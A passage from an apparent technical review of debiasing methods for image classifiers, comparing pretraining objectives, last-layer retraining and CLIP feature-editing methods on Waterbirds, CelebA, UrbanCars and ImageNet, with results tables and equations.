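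A dataset with no bias-conflicting images causes a similar problem. Each shortcut value appears with only one class, unlike in MPI3D, where each colour appears with several shapes, so a classifier can use the shortcut and make no errors. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports that existing methods often scored below chance on bias-conflicting test images after training on such data. It instead detects likely shortcuts and edits the images to create the missing combinations. The edited images can also serve as a validation set for choosing a model.

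Other recent methods also use a biased classifier but obtain it differently. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) trains an ordinary network on CelebA for one epoch and uses its predictions as stand-in shortcut labels, because it assumes that networks learn shortcuts first. This method needs no self-supervised encoder, but training must stop before the network learns the exceptions to the shortcuts. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses the images a biased classifier is most confident about, instead of its errors. It breaks these images into visual concepts and identifies those that most strongly activate the classifier. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) works with frozen CLIP features and considers pairs of images from different classes that share a shortcut value.

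*Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) instead presents a method, UOW, that is designed to remove the shortcut from the encoder. UOW makes the distribution of features the same for every value of the shortcut, so that under ideal conditions the features contain no information about it. UOW requires knowing the shortcut during pretraining, while uLA and DeFund are designed to work without that information. If UOW succeeds, its encoder cannot provide the biased predictions that uLA and DeFund depend on.

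## Comparing pretrained starting points under the same debiasing

uLA and DeFund rely on the encoder to find bias-conflicting images, so changing the encoder also changes the debiasing. Last-layer retraining avoids this problem because it takes the groups from labels. Researchers can apply it in the same way to encoders with different pretraining and compare how well the features work.

In these comparisons, encoders pretrained on ImageNet without labels mostly perform nearly as well as those pretrained with labels. Without debiasing, stronger pretraining can raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to about 90%, but on CelebA the best of 78 models reached only 51%.

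### Last-layer retraining as a test of features

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to measure how much an encoder's features reveal about the class. They follow the procedure that Kirichenko and colleagues introduced, in which a network trained on the biased data keeps its encoder e and gets a new final layer. From the validation set they draw ten random subsets B<sub>1</sub> to B<sub>10</sub>, each with the same number of examples from every group. They fit a logistic regression to the features of each subset and average the weights:

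$$\hat w_j=\arg\min_w\sum_{(x,y)\in B_j}\ell\left(w^\top e(x),\,y\right),\qquad \bar w=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\hat w_j$$

where ℓ is the logistic loss. Because the shortcut doesn't predict the label in any B<sub>j</sub>, the final worst-group accuracy depends mainly on how well a linear classifier can recognise the class from the features.

Retraining the last layer shows whether a debiasing method improves the features or only the way the last layer weights them. On Waterbirds, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%. After last-layer retraining, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. On all six datasets tested, no group-robust method beat ordinary training by more than two points once both had a retrained last layer. Group DRO's advantage therefore came mostly from the last layer, and ordinary training on biased labels had produced equally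 good features.

The method's success seems to depend on the group balance of the retraining data. Zhang (2025), in the thesis *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, tested two other explanations for why retraining works. One was that the held-out features have not collapsed to a single point per class, and the other was that retraining finds the boundary with the widest margin. Neither explanation fit the results. Worst-group accuracy rose with the share of minority-group examples in the retraining data, so a fair comparison of encoders has to keep that share the same.

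### Five starting points for one network

Izmailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights and from four sets of weights pretrained on ImageNet, then retrained the last layer of each model. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and two datasets whose images look little like ImageNet's. One contains satellite images of 62 kinds of land use and building, grouped by region of the world, and its test images are newer than its training images. The other contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Most X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition, so a model can use the drain as a shortcut.

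The table shows worst-group accuracy, except for the X-rays, where it shows the lower of two AUCs, one for patients with a drain and one for patients without.

| Pretraining on ImageNet | Waterbirds | CelebA | Satellite images | Chest X-rays (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 56% | 86% | 28% | 0.69 |
| With labels | 94% | 88% | 44% | 0.73 |
| DINO | 89% | 89% | 40% | 0.74 |
| SimCLR | 85% | 89% | 41% | 0.72 |
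| Barlow Twins | 88% | 87% | 45% | 0.68 |

Pretraining with labels was clearly best only on Waterbirds. On each of the other datasets, at least one self-supervised encoder scored a point higher, but no objective was consistently best. Barlow Twins did best on the satellite images and worst on the X-rays. Differences of a few points are probably not meaningful, because in different parts of the study, a ResNet-50 pretrained with ImageNet's labels scored 91.1%, 92.9% and 94% on Waterbirds after last-layer retraining.

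Supervised encoders may lead on Waterbirds because their pretraining labels overlap with the task. ImageNet has many bird classes, so a network pretrained with its labels has already learned to tell species apart. The overlap is larger in ImageNet-22k, a bigger collection whose classes include many of the species in Waterbirds. A ConvNeXt Large, a modern convolutional network, reached 94.0% after pretraining on ImageNet-22k when only its last layer was retrained. Also training the encoder on Waterbirds raised this only to 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features. For the same reason, the lower scores of self-supervised encoders on Waterbirds are weak evidence of a stronger background bias, since these encoders may just have learned less about birds.

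Models trained from random weights did almost as well as pretrained ones on CelebA but much worse on Waterbirds. CelebA has more than 200,000 images, which is probably enough to learn about hair from scratch, while Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 for training. Izmailov and colleagues repeated the comparison with BERT on sentence inference. Pretraining was crucial there, but the choice of pretraining text mattered less.

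These scores combine the benefit of better features with any harm from bias, so the pretrained encoders could still have passed on bias. All four also learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so comparing them with one another won't reveal any harmful correlation in those photographs that every objective picks up.

### Ordinary accuracy as a guide to the features

Practitioners can measure ordinary accuracy without group labels. To test whether it helps in choosing an encoder, Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on the satellite images and X-rays, using many architectures and kinds of pretraining. On Waterbirds, each additional point of ordinary accuracy was associated with about 3.9 more points of worst-group accuracy after retraining, compared with 4.6 on CelebA. The relation was almost perfectly linear on both datasets (r² rounds to 1.0),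 strong on the satellite images (0.8) and weak on the X-rays (0.2).

Ordinary accuracy was less useful for predicting worst-group accuracy before retraining. Many Waterbirds models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, whatever their ordinary accuracy. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose with ordinary accuracy at first, but stayed between 40% and about 50% for the strongest models. A ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy, 51%, with an ordinary accuracy of 95.45%, although a larger network had an ordinary accuracy of 96.2%. After retraining, the best CelebA model reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%. High ordinary accuracy therefore suggests that a model has good features, but doesn't show that its classifier relies on them.

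Izmailov and colleagues also trained last layers to predict the shortcut instead of the class. On Waterbirds, training the encoder on the biased images didn't consistently make the background easier or harder to predict. Much of the background information in the final encoders must therefore have already been there after pretraining, but last-layer retraining still worked. On CelebA, fine-tuning made gender harder to predict in many of the models, even though gender is correlated with hair colour in the labelled data.

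### Pretraining with and without labels on the same biased images

In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) trained every encoder on the biased dataset alone, so overlap with ImageNet can't affect their results. They compared training with labels, three view-matching methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and several autoencoders. They then froze each encoder and trained two linear classifiers on its features, one on the biased data and one on a smaller set without the correlation.

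For an encoder f, let c<sub>i</sub> be the classifier trained on biased data and c<sub>o</sub> the one trained without the correlation. If acc<sub>o</sub> is accuracy on test images without the correlation, the difference

$$b=\mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_o)-\mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_i)$$

is the accuracy lost because the classifier, and not the encoder, learned the shortcut.

The comparison used two artificial datasets in which the shortcut predicted every training label. In one, each image combined a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a plane. In the other, a shape's colour always revealed which of three shapes it was. The table shows how well the classifiers recognised the vehicle and the shape once the shortcut no longer helped. The figures for the biased classifiers follow from the reported values of b.

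| Encoder training | Vehicle, biased classifier | Vehicle, unbiased classifier | Shape, biased classifier | Shape, unbiased classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View matching (average) | 51.3% | 86.1% | 33.4% | 82.7% |
| Autoencoders (average) | 50.6% | 79.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% |
| Labels | 50.7% | 51.5% | 33.3% | 44.0% |

All the classifiers trained on biased labels did about as well as guessing (50% on vehicles and 33.3% on shapes). The encoders' scores differed only when the classifier had unbiased data. View matching had kept information about the vehicle that training with labels had almost entirely left out. This is strong evidence that pretraining without labels can preserve features that debiasing needs, and that these features help little without debiasing.

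These results seem to conflict with the feature suppression that Robinson and colleagues found in contrastive encoders. Shi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that study not separating the classifier's bias from the encoder's. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hamidieh and colleagues trained their classifiers on balanced data and still got poor results from SimSiam. The type of shortcut may also matter. A crop can leave out most of the handwritten digit, so the encoder sometimes has to match two views by the vehicle, but it is harder to crop out the sea around a gull. The pretraining objective also had a large effect. On shapes, BYOL reached 91.1% with an unbiased classifier, while SimSiam reached only 69.2%.

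The advantage was smaller on real images. Shi and colleagues used tissue scans from several hospitals, where the task is to detect breast cancer, and the same kind of satellite images as Izmailov and colleagues. They also made versions of both training sets in which the hospital or region fully predicted the label. With classifiers trained on images from the new hospital or period, the results were:

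| Dataset | View matching | Autoencoders | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue scans, original | 89.8% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| Tissue scans, full correlation | 80.9% | 83.1% | 73.4% |
| Satellite images, original | 29.6% | 22.8% | 35.6% |
| Satellite images, full correlation | 26.9% | 18.3% | 25.7% |

The satellite figures are worst-group accuracies. Adding the correlation did the most harm to the encoders trained with labels. On the satellite images, they went from a clear lead to slightly behind view matching. On the tissue scans, view matching's lead over labels grew from 3 points to 7.5, although the labelled result had a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs.

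Shi and colleagues also emphasise that the self-supervised encoders lost less accuracy when the data changed. On the original satellite images, worst-group accuracy fell by 9.1 points for encoders trained by view matching and 37.7 points for those trained with labels. But the encoders trained with labels started at 73.3%, compared with 38.7% for view matching, and still finished higher. A small drop can therefore reflect low initial accuracy rather than robustness.

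### Larger encoders and more pretraining data

In *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) asked whether a strong enough encoder could make debiasing unnecessary. They froze 18 encoders and trained an ordinary linear classifier on top of each, using the biased Waterbirds images without group labels. All the encoders had learned from labels or from the hashtags in SWAG, a much larger image collection than ImageNet, so the study doesn't test self-supervised pretraining.

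| Encoder | ImageNet | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY 32GF (convolutional) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| ViT-B-16 (transformer) | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ViT-L-16 (larger transformer) | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% |

The largest transformer, pretrained on SWAG and then on ImageNet, reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1%. Mehta and colleagues point out that this is above the 89.2% they list for group DRO, which needs group labels. But the group DRO result comes from a much smaller ResNet-50, so the two aren't directly comparable. When they froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on it, worst-group accuracy was only 69.7%.

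Pretraining data mattered more than model size. With ImageNet alone, worst-group accuracy was 61.2% for ResNet-18 and 69.7% for ResNet-50, but fell to 67.1% for the larger ResNet-152. Mehta and colleagues also conclude that large transformers do better than large convolutional networks, but this depends on the pretraining. With SWAG alone, the best convolutional network scored 84.4% and the best transformer 82.1%. The transformer scored higher only after further training with ImageNet's labels, which include birds.

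*Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark of shifts in how common different groups are, also found large effects of pretraining data. ViT-B, a transformer, had an average of 45.8% over nine worst-group accuracies on image datasets after supervised pretraining on ImageNet, compared with 59.2% after supervised pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K and 63.8% on SWAG. More data did not always help, since two sets of CLIP weights averaged only 47.7% and 49.5%.

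On the same benchmark, Barlow Twins and supervised pretraining on ImageNet have similar averages (57.2% and 56.6%), but individual results differ by as much as 15 points in one direction and 13 in the other. Scores of 20.0%, 33.3% and 40.0% appear repeatedly, which suggests that some of the worst groups have only a few test images. One or two images could therefore change which encoder looks better.

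The effect of model size also depends on how researchers balance the labelled data. Zhang reports that, with class balancing, enlarging a ConvNeXt-V2 from 3.4 million to 88 million parameters raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.2% to 81.1%. Without class balancing, a larger model could do more than ten percentage points worse. A study may therefore find no benefit from a larger encoder because of a problem with its training data.

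### Higher accuracy without smaller gaps

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared ImageNet weights with random ones on seven datasets, most of them photographs of people or medical images. They used ordinary training without debiasing and searched the same range of settings for both. Pretrained models were generally more accurate, especially on small datasets, and the disadvantaged group usually benefited too, but the gap between groups did not consistently shrink. Similarly, in Wang and Russakovsky's experiments on CelebA, MoCo was both the most accurate and the most biased encoder for recognising bags under the eyes.

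The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers define it. One of the benchmark's measures compares accuracy across values of the sensitive attribute, which for Waterbirds is the background. After ordinary training from pretrained weights, accuracy on the two backgrounds differed by only 2.9 points. This is partly because a land background helps the model recognise landbirds but makes waterbirds harder to recognise, and the two effects partly cancel out. When Tan and colleagues instead compared birds of the same kind on different backgrounds, accuracy differed by an average of about 33 points. Last-layer retraining reduced this to about 2 points. Their results on pretraining were also mixed on the other measures, so that finding doesn't depend on the weaker one.

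Tuning can also affect the comparison. In the benchmark, changing only the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, raised accuracy on the worse background in Waterbirds from 83.7% to 87.1%, a change about as large as many of the differences between pretraining methods. The optimiser had more influence than batch size or network depth in 23 of the 35 combinations of dataset and measure. Training every encoder with the same settings may therefore favour the one those settings happen to suit.

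Increasing model size didn't reliably help models that answer questions about images either. Averaged over the datasets, the gap was 10.1 points for Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters and 11.1 points with 90 billion. Switching model families made more difference than increasing size.

### Supervised, DINO and masked-autoencoder transformers

Worst-group accuracy can be computed only when the shortcut is known. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much ImageNet classifiers rely on anything outside the labelled object. It compares three transformers with the same architecture: one trained with labels, one pretrained with DINO and one pretrained as a masked autoencoder.

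A transformer can process an image with patches missing, so they removed one patch at a time and measured how far the model's confidence in the correct class fell. If ŷ is the original confidence and ŷ<sub>−k</sub> the confidence without patch k, the influence of that patch is Δ<sub>k</sub> = ŷ − ŷ<sub>−k</sub>. Their average index is

$$\text{A-TSI}=\frac{\text{mean of }\Delta_k\text{ outside the object's bounding box}}{\text{mean of }\Delta_k\text{ inside it}} .$$

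For example, if removing a patch lowers confidence by an average of 0.01 outside the box and 0.02 inside it, the index is 0.5. A second index, M-TSI, uses the most influential patch in each region instead of the average, so it can detect a model that relies on a small watermark.

| Images | Index | Labels | DINO | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models correct | A-TSI | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
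| All three models correct | M-TSI | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| At least one model wrong | A-TSI | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| At least one model wrong | M-TSI | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

When all three models were correct, DINO relied least on the surroundings and the masked autoencoder relied most, with the supervised model between them. Treating self-supervised pretraining as a single condition would therefore be misleading. The differences were much smaller on the harder images.

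Patches outside the box aren't necessarily shortcuts. Some boxes miss part of the object, and for very small objects the surroundings may be the only practical way to recognise the scene. On images that all three models classified correctly, each model's average M-TSI score was highest for ping-pong balls, ice-hockey pucks and space bars. The DINO and masked-autoencoder models also needed labelled training before they could name ImageNet classes, so the differences may not come from pretraining alone. Kang and colleagues suggest that DINO's teacher mostly passes robust features to its student, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

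### Whether better pretraining can replace debiasing

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) proposes as a general rule that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to inputs unlike its fine-tuning data, but does not correct failures caused by bias in that data. The paper introduces the idea with logistic regression. The linear classifier used earlier to explain bias transfer shows why the rule could hold.

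Split the classifier's weights into two parts, w = u + v, where u lies in the span of the fine-tuning inputs and v is at right angles to all of them. As before, fine-tuning changes u but leaves v as pretraining set it. If the loss has a single minimum over u, training for long enough leads to the same u from any starting point. For a new input x within the span,

$$w^\top x = u^\top x + v^\top x = u^\top x,$$

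so pretraining has no effect on the prediction. It matters only for inputs that are partly outside the span, which require extrapolation. If the fine-tuning data contain both kinds of bird on both backgrounds, but in very unequal numbers, the same argument suggests that pretraining won't stop the classifier from using the background.

The argument assumes that the classifier's inputs stay the same, but a different encoder changes them. It could strengthen the features that identify the bird or weaken the background features, and the same biased labels could then produce a less biased classifier.

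The table lists the main comparisons that test the rule. The studies used different networks and settings, so results can be compared only within a row or between rows for the same study and dataset.

| Study | Encoder | Pretraining data | Adaptation | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Labels / view matching | The biased images | Frozen, biased classifier | Accuracy on vehicles | 50.7% / 51.3% |
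| Shi and colleagues | Labels / view matching | The biased images | Frozen, unbiased classifier | Accuracy on vehicles | 51.5% / 86.1% |
| Izmailov and colleagues | Best of 78 models | Various | Full fine-tuning | CelebA, worst group | 51% |
| Izmailov and colleagues | Best of 78 models | Various | Full fine-tuning, last-layer retraining | CelebA, worst group | 92.2% |
| Izmailov and colleagues | ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | Full fine-tuning | Waterbirds, worst group | 88.9% |
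| Izmailov and colleagues | ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | Full fine-tuning, last-layer retraining | Waterbirds, worst group | 97.2% |
| Mehta and colleagues | ViT-L-16 | ImageNet / SWAG, then ImageNet | Frozen, biased classifier | Waterbirds, worst group | 66.7% / 87.1% |
| Tan and colleagues | Random / pretrained weights | None / ImageNet | Ordinary training | Gaps between groups | No consistent change |
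| Kang and colleagues | Labels / DINO / masked autoencoder | ImageNet | ImageNet classifier, no debiasing | A-TSI, all models correct | 0.54 / 0.33 / 0.61 |

The CelebA results fit the rule well. None of the 78 starting points produced a classifier that did well on the worst group from biased labels alone, but changing only the last layer raised the best result by about 40 points. The vehicle results also fit the rule, since better features made no difference until the classifier had unbiased data.

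Waterbirds is an exception. Its training set includes every combination of bird and background, so the failure comes from bias rather than missing combinations, yet stronger pretraining raised worst-group accuracy to almost 90% without debiasing. Pretraining probably made the birds easier to learn than the backgrounds, especially when the pretraining labels included bird species. Pretraining on ImageNet or SWAG may not give hair colour a similar advantage over gender. Repeating the Waterbirds comparison with the bird classes removed from the pretraining labels would test this explanation directly.

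*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* also argues that pretraining and debiasing complement each other. If pretraining provides the ability to extrapolate, the fine-tuning dataset can be small and less varied, which makes it more practical to debias. The ResNet-50 results on Waterbirds support using both, since the same last-layer retraining reached 56% with random weights and between 85% and 89% with self-supervised weights. In the uLA experiments on CelebA and corrupted CIFAR-10, pretraining and debiasing also worked best together.

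## Frozen web-trained encoders on a dataset with two shortcuts

Waterbirds and CelebA each have one known shortcut, so a debiasing method can succeed on them by making a model ignore a single cue. Photographs usually contain several such cues. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to test whether a model that stops using one shortcut relies more on another.

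A recent preprint used UrbanCars to test debiasing methods on frozen encoders such as CLIP. Several methods that edit CLIP's features had lower worst-group accuracy than a linear classifier without debiasing. DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder trained without captions, did almost as well with no debiasing as CLIP did with the best method.

### How UrbanCars works

Each UrbanCars image has a car in the centre, a smaller object to its right and a background. The task is to classify the car's body type as urban (sedans and hatchbacks) or country (vans, pickups and SUVs). The backgrounds are also either urban (an alley, for example) or country (a forest road), and so are the objects (a fire hydrant or a cow).

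In the training set, the background and the object each match the class in 95% of images, independently of each other. Each class has 4,000 training images, according to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, so 3,610 follow both correlations, 190 break only the background one, 190 break only the object one and 10 break both. The 500 test images have neither correlation, so each of the eight groups has about 62 images.

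Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with several debiasing methods. The table shows accuracy on images distributed like the training set, and how many percentage points it dropped when the background, the object or both were unusual for the class.

| Method | Shortcut labels in training | Accuracy, like training set | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
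| Ordinary training | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

When group DRO had labels only for the background, the model relied less on the background but more than twice as much on the object. Labels for the object alone had the opposite effect. Even with both labels, last-layer retraining lost 45 points on the hardest images, possibly because its balanced data came from the training set. The smallest groups there have only 10 images, so a balanced set can have at most 80.

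Methods that use a model's errors to find bias-conflicting images had a similar problem, because the network learned the two shortcuts at different times. After one epoch, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object when it used errors from the first epoch. Using errors from the second epoch had the opposite effect. uLA and DeFund also depend on one classifier's errors, so they could have the same problem, but Li and colleagues did not test them.

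A second shortcut doesn't always make a model worse. *MiMu* (2025) reports that models trained with both a background and a watermark shortcut performed better than models trained with one of the two alone, but worse than models trained with the other alone. It also points out that UrbanCars fixes the size and position of the added objects, so results on UrbanCars may not hold for ordinary photographs.

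### A watermark shortcut in ImageNet

Li and colleagues tested only ResNet-50 on UrbanCars. They compared self-supervised encoders on ImageNet, where they had discovered a shortcut that nobody had added deliberately. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because they come from carton factories' websites. No carton image in the validation set has one.

To measure reliance on the watermark, they added a similar one to every validation image. A model that associates watermarks with cartons should make more mistakes on other objects but recognise cartons more often. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each carton image changes carton accuracy by two percentage points.

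| Network | Pretraining | Use of ImageNet labels | Drop in overall accuracy | Rise in carton accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | All weights | 26.7 | 40 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v3 | Linear classifier | 20.7 | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | All weights | 6.7 | 26 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo v3 | Linear classifier | 16.0 | 22 |
| ViT-B/16 | Masked autoencoder | Full fine-tuning | 4.6 | 24 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, OpenAI's data | None | 4.4 | 12 |
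| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, LAION-400M | None | 4.9 | 12 |

Pretraining without labels did not remove the shortcut, but MoCo v3 and the masked autoencoder could have learned it during the later labelled training. That training also changed a different set of weights in each model.

The masked autoencoder relied slightly less on backgrounds than the supervised network (a gap of 4.5 points against 5.4), while MoCo v3 relied on them more (7.8). Kang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a masked autoencoder relied more on the surroundings than a supervised network on images that both classified correctly. The ranking of pretraining objectives can therefore depend on the test.

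The CLIP results are better evidence that pretraining itself can introduce a shortcut, because these models were never trained on ImageNet's labels. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, the web collection used to train one of the CLIP models. The watermark raised that model's average probability of "carton" on carton images by 13.8 points, compared with only 1.8 points for OpenAI's model. Training a second CLIP model without the watermarked cartons would show how much of the effect comes from them.

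### Using text to edit image features

CLIP places images and text in the same feature space, so a phrase such as "water background" can supply a direction to remove from image features. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, used this in a method called RoboShot. It asks a language model for misleading differences between the classes and converts each into a direction v by subtracting the text features of one phrase from those of another. It then removes that direction from the image features x:

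$$\hat x=x-\frac{x^\top v}{v^\top v}\,v$$

RoboShot also asks for genuine differences, such as beak length, and strengthens those directions.

The paper illustrates the method with a landbird on water, whose features are 0.7 on a water axis and 0.3 on a landbird axis. The class "waterbird" has the features 0.4 and −0.6, and "landbird" has −0.4 and 0.6. The waterbird score is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10 and the landbird score is −0.10, so the model wrongly predicts "waterbird". If the language model's answer gives a direction that is mostly water but partly landbird, at 0.9 and 0.1, removing it changes the image's features to about −0.02 and 0.22 and raises the landbird score to 0.14. This corrects the prediction but also removes about a quarter of the landbird feature.

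Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, learn the edit from text instead. A language model proposes shortcuts and writes scene descriptions that combine each class with each shortcut value. PRISM trains a linear projection to bring descriptions of the same class together when their shortcuts differ, and to separate descriptions of different classes that share a shortcut. It then applies this projection to the image features. A simpler version, PRISM-mini, puts the text features of the proposed shortcuts into the columns of a matrix A and removes every direction that they span:

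$$P=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

PRISM raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.4% to 84.2% without using any training images. PRISM-mini reached 69.5% and RoboShot 45.2% in the same comparison. PRISM's results depend heavily on the language model. On CelebA, it reached 84.0% with GPT-4o but 58.9% with Llama 3.2, below the 72.8% without debiasing.

FairerCLIP requires a person to name the shortcut, and learns new image and text features that depend less on it. SEM, which doesn't need the shortcut named, splits CLIP's text features into many units and suppresses those that respond too generally to be specific to a class.

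### Text-guided debiasing on UrbanCars

In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues tested these methods on UrbanCars with a frozen CLIP encoder. They classified the edited features with a cosine rule, which chooses the class whose text prompt is most similar to the image, and with a linear head, a logistic regression trained on the biased images. The table shows overall accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, where the worst group is one in which both shortcuts are misleading.

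| Method | Who names the shortcuts | Cosine rule | Linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | Nobody | 50.0% / 0.0% | 81.18% / 38.71% |
| RoboShot | Language model | 51.8% / 0.0% | 72.4% / 8.1% |
| PRISM | Language model | 53.4% / 1.6% | 61.5% / 3.23% |
| PRISM | Researchers (true shortcuts) | 59.5% / 30.7% | 67.9% / 17.74% |
| PRISM-mini | Language model | 53.6% / 6.5% | 73.8% / 11.3% |
| PRISM-mini | Researchers (true shortcuts) | 55.7% / 9.7% | 76.6% / 21.0% |
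| FairerCLIP | Researchers | 81.3% / 58.1% | 50.8% / 8.1% |
| SEM | Nobody | 78.6% / 61.3% | Not applicable |

With a linear head, every text-guided method did worse than no debiasing. PRISM classified about two of the 62 worst-group images correctly, compared with 24 for the unedited features. SEM has no separate result because it leaves the image features unchanged.

Under the cosine rule, however, CLIP's own worst-group accuracy was zero, and every method except RoboShot improved on it. FairerCLIP and SEM also did much better than the linear head without debiasing. The claim that debiasing makes CLIP worse on UrbanCars therefore holds for RoboShot, PRISM and PRISM-mini, but not for every method.

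### Why naming the shortcuts did not fix the problem

A language model can predict that country cars often appear on country roads, but it is unlikely to predict that a cow will stand to the right of each one. Mertia and colleagues therefore gave PRISM and PRISM-mini the true shortcuts. Both improved, but neither did as well as a linear head on the unedited features.

They suggest that this happened because the text directions for the background and the object overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. Let b and o be these two directions, each with length 1. Removing b from o leaves

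$$o'=o-0.58\,b,\qquad \|o'\|=\sqrt{1-0.58^2}\approx 0.81.$$

About 81% of the object direction's length remains, so the classifier can switch from the background to the remaining object signal. Removing more directions can prevent this but can also remove class information, as in the landbird example.

The overlap can't fully explain PRISM-mini's result, because its projection removes everything in the span of the named shortcuts, however much they overlap. The text directions may poorly match the directions that represent the same shortcuts in images, or the projection may have removed too much class information. Either could have caused the fall in overall accuracy, since stronger reliance on the shortcuts also lowers accuracy on a balanced test set. Training a linear head on balanced data would help tell the two explanations apart.

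The class names may also have made the task harder. The descriptions in the supplement use "urban car" and "country car", which describe a setting at least as much as a body type. Removing text directions for urban and country settings could easily weaken the distinction between these names.

The test with true shortcuts was also less favourable to PRISM than it appears. The researchers let vehicle type vary freely in the descriptions for each class, even though body type defines the classes. One example for an urban car describes an SUV, which UrbanCars counts as a country car. PRISM may therefore have learned to ignore some of the information it needed. PRISM-mini's result is stronger evidence that naming the shortcuts isn't enough, because PRISM-mini received only the shortcut values, not these descriptions.

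These methods can also fail when a dataset has only one shortcut. On Waterbirds, for example, a linear head on unedited CLIP features had a worst-group accuracy of 73.7%, while RoboShot, FairerCLIP, PRISM and PRISM-mini all did worse (60.9% to 70.6%). PRISM beat the linear baseline on two other single-shortcut datasets, one of actions in typical places and one of faces.

### Finding shortcuts in pairs of similar images

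Mertia and colleagues propose using image features instead of text to find the shortcuts. They measured the cosine similarity between pairs of training images. It averaged 0.630 for pairs with the same class and background, 0.589 when only the background differed, and 0.584 when only the class differed. CLIP's features therefore separate backgrounds almost as strongly as they separate the two kinds of car.

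The most similar images from different classes should then often share a shortcut. The researchers used a similarity threshold to select 986 of the 16 million cross-class pairs.

| What the two images share | All cross-class pairs | Most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut | 81.9% | 5.2% |
| Background only | 8.6% | 35.2% |
| Object only | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Both | 0.9% | 47.6% |
| At least one | 18.1% | 94.8% |

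The figures for all pairs follow from how Li and colleagues built the dataset. An urban car and a country car share a background if exactly one of them breaks the correlation, which happens with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. The probability is the same for the object, so the probability of sharing at least one is 1 − 0.905², or 18.1%. The rise to 94.8% comes from CLIP's features. Among pairs that share only one shortcut, nearly three times as many share the background as the object, perhaps because the background covers much more of the image.

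Their method uses these pairs to train a linear map W. If z<sub>i</sub> is Wx<sub>i</sub> rescaled to length 1, and s<sub>ij</sub> is the cosine similarity of z<sub>i</sub> and z<sub>j</sub>, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\max(0,\,s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}})+\frac{1}{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal Q}\max(0,\,m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij})$$

where P contains the very similar pairs from different classes and Q contains dissimilar pairs from the same class. The loss pushes the first kind apart and pulls the second together, but only until their similarities reach the margins m<sub>push</sub> and m<sub>pull</sub>. Two images in P often share a background, so much of what remains to separate them is the car. The method needs class labels but no shortcut labels or text.

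An invertible map does not add or remove information. Apart from the rescaling, a linear classifier with weights w on the new features is the same as one with weights W<sup>⊤</sup>w on the old ones:

$$w^\top(Wx)=(W^\top w)^\top x.$$

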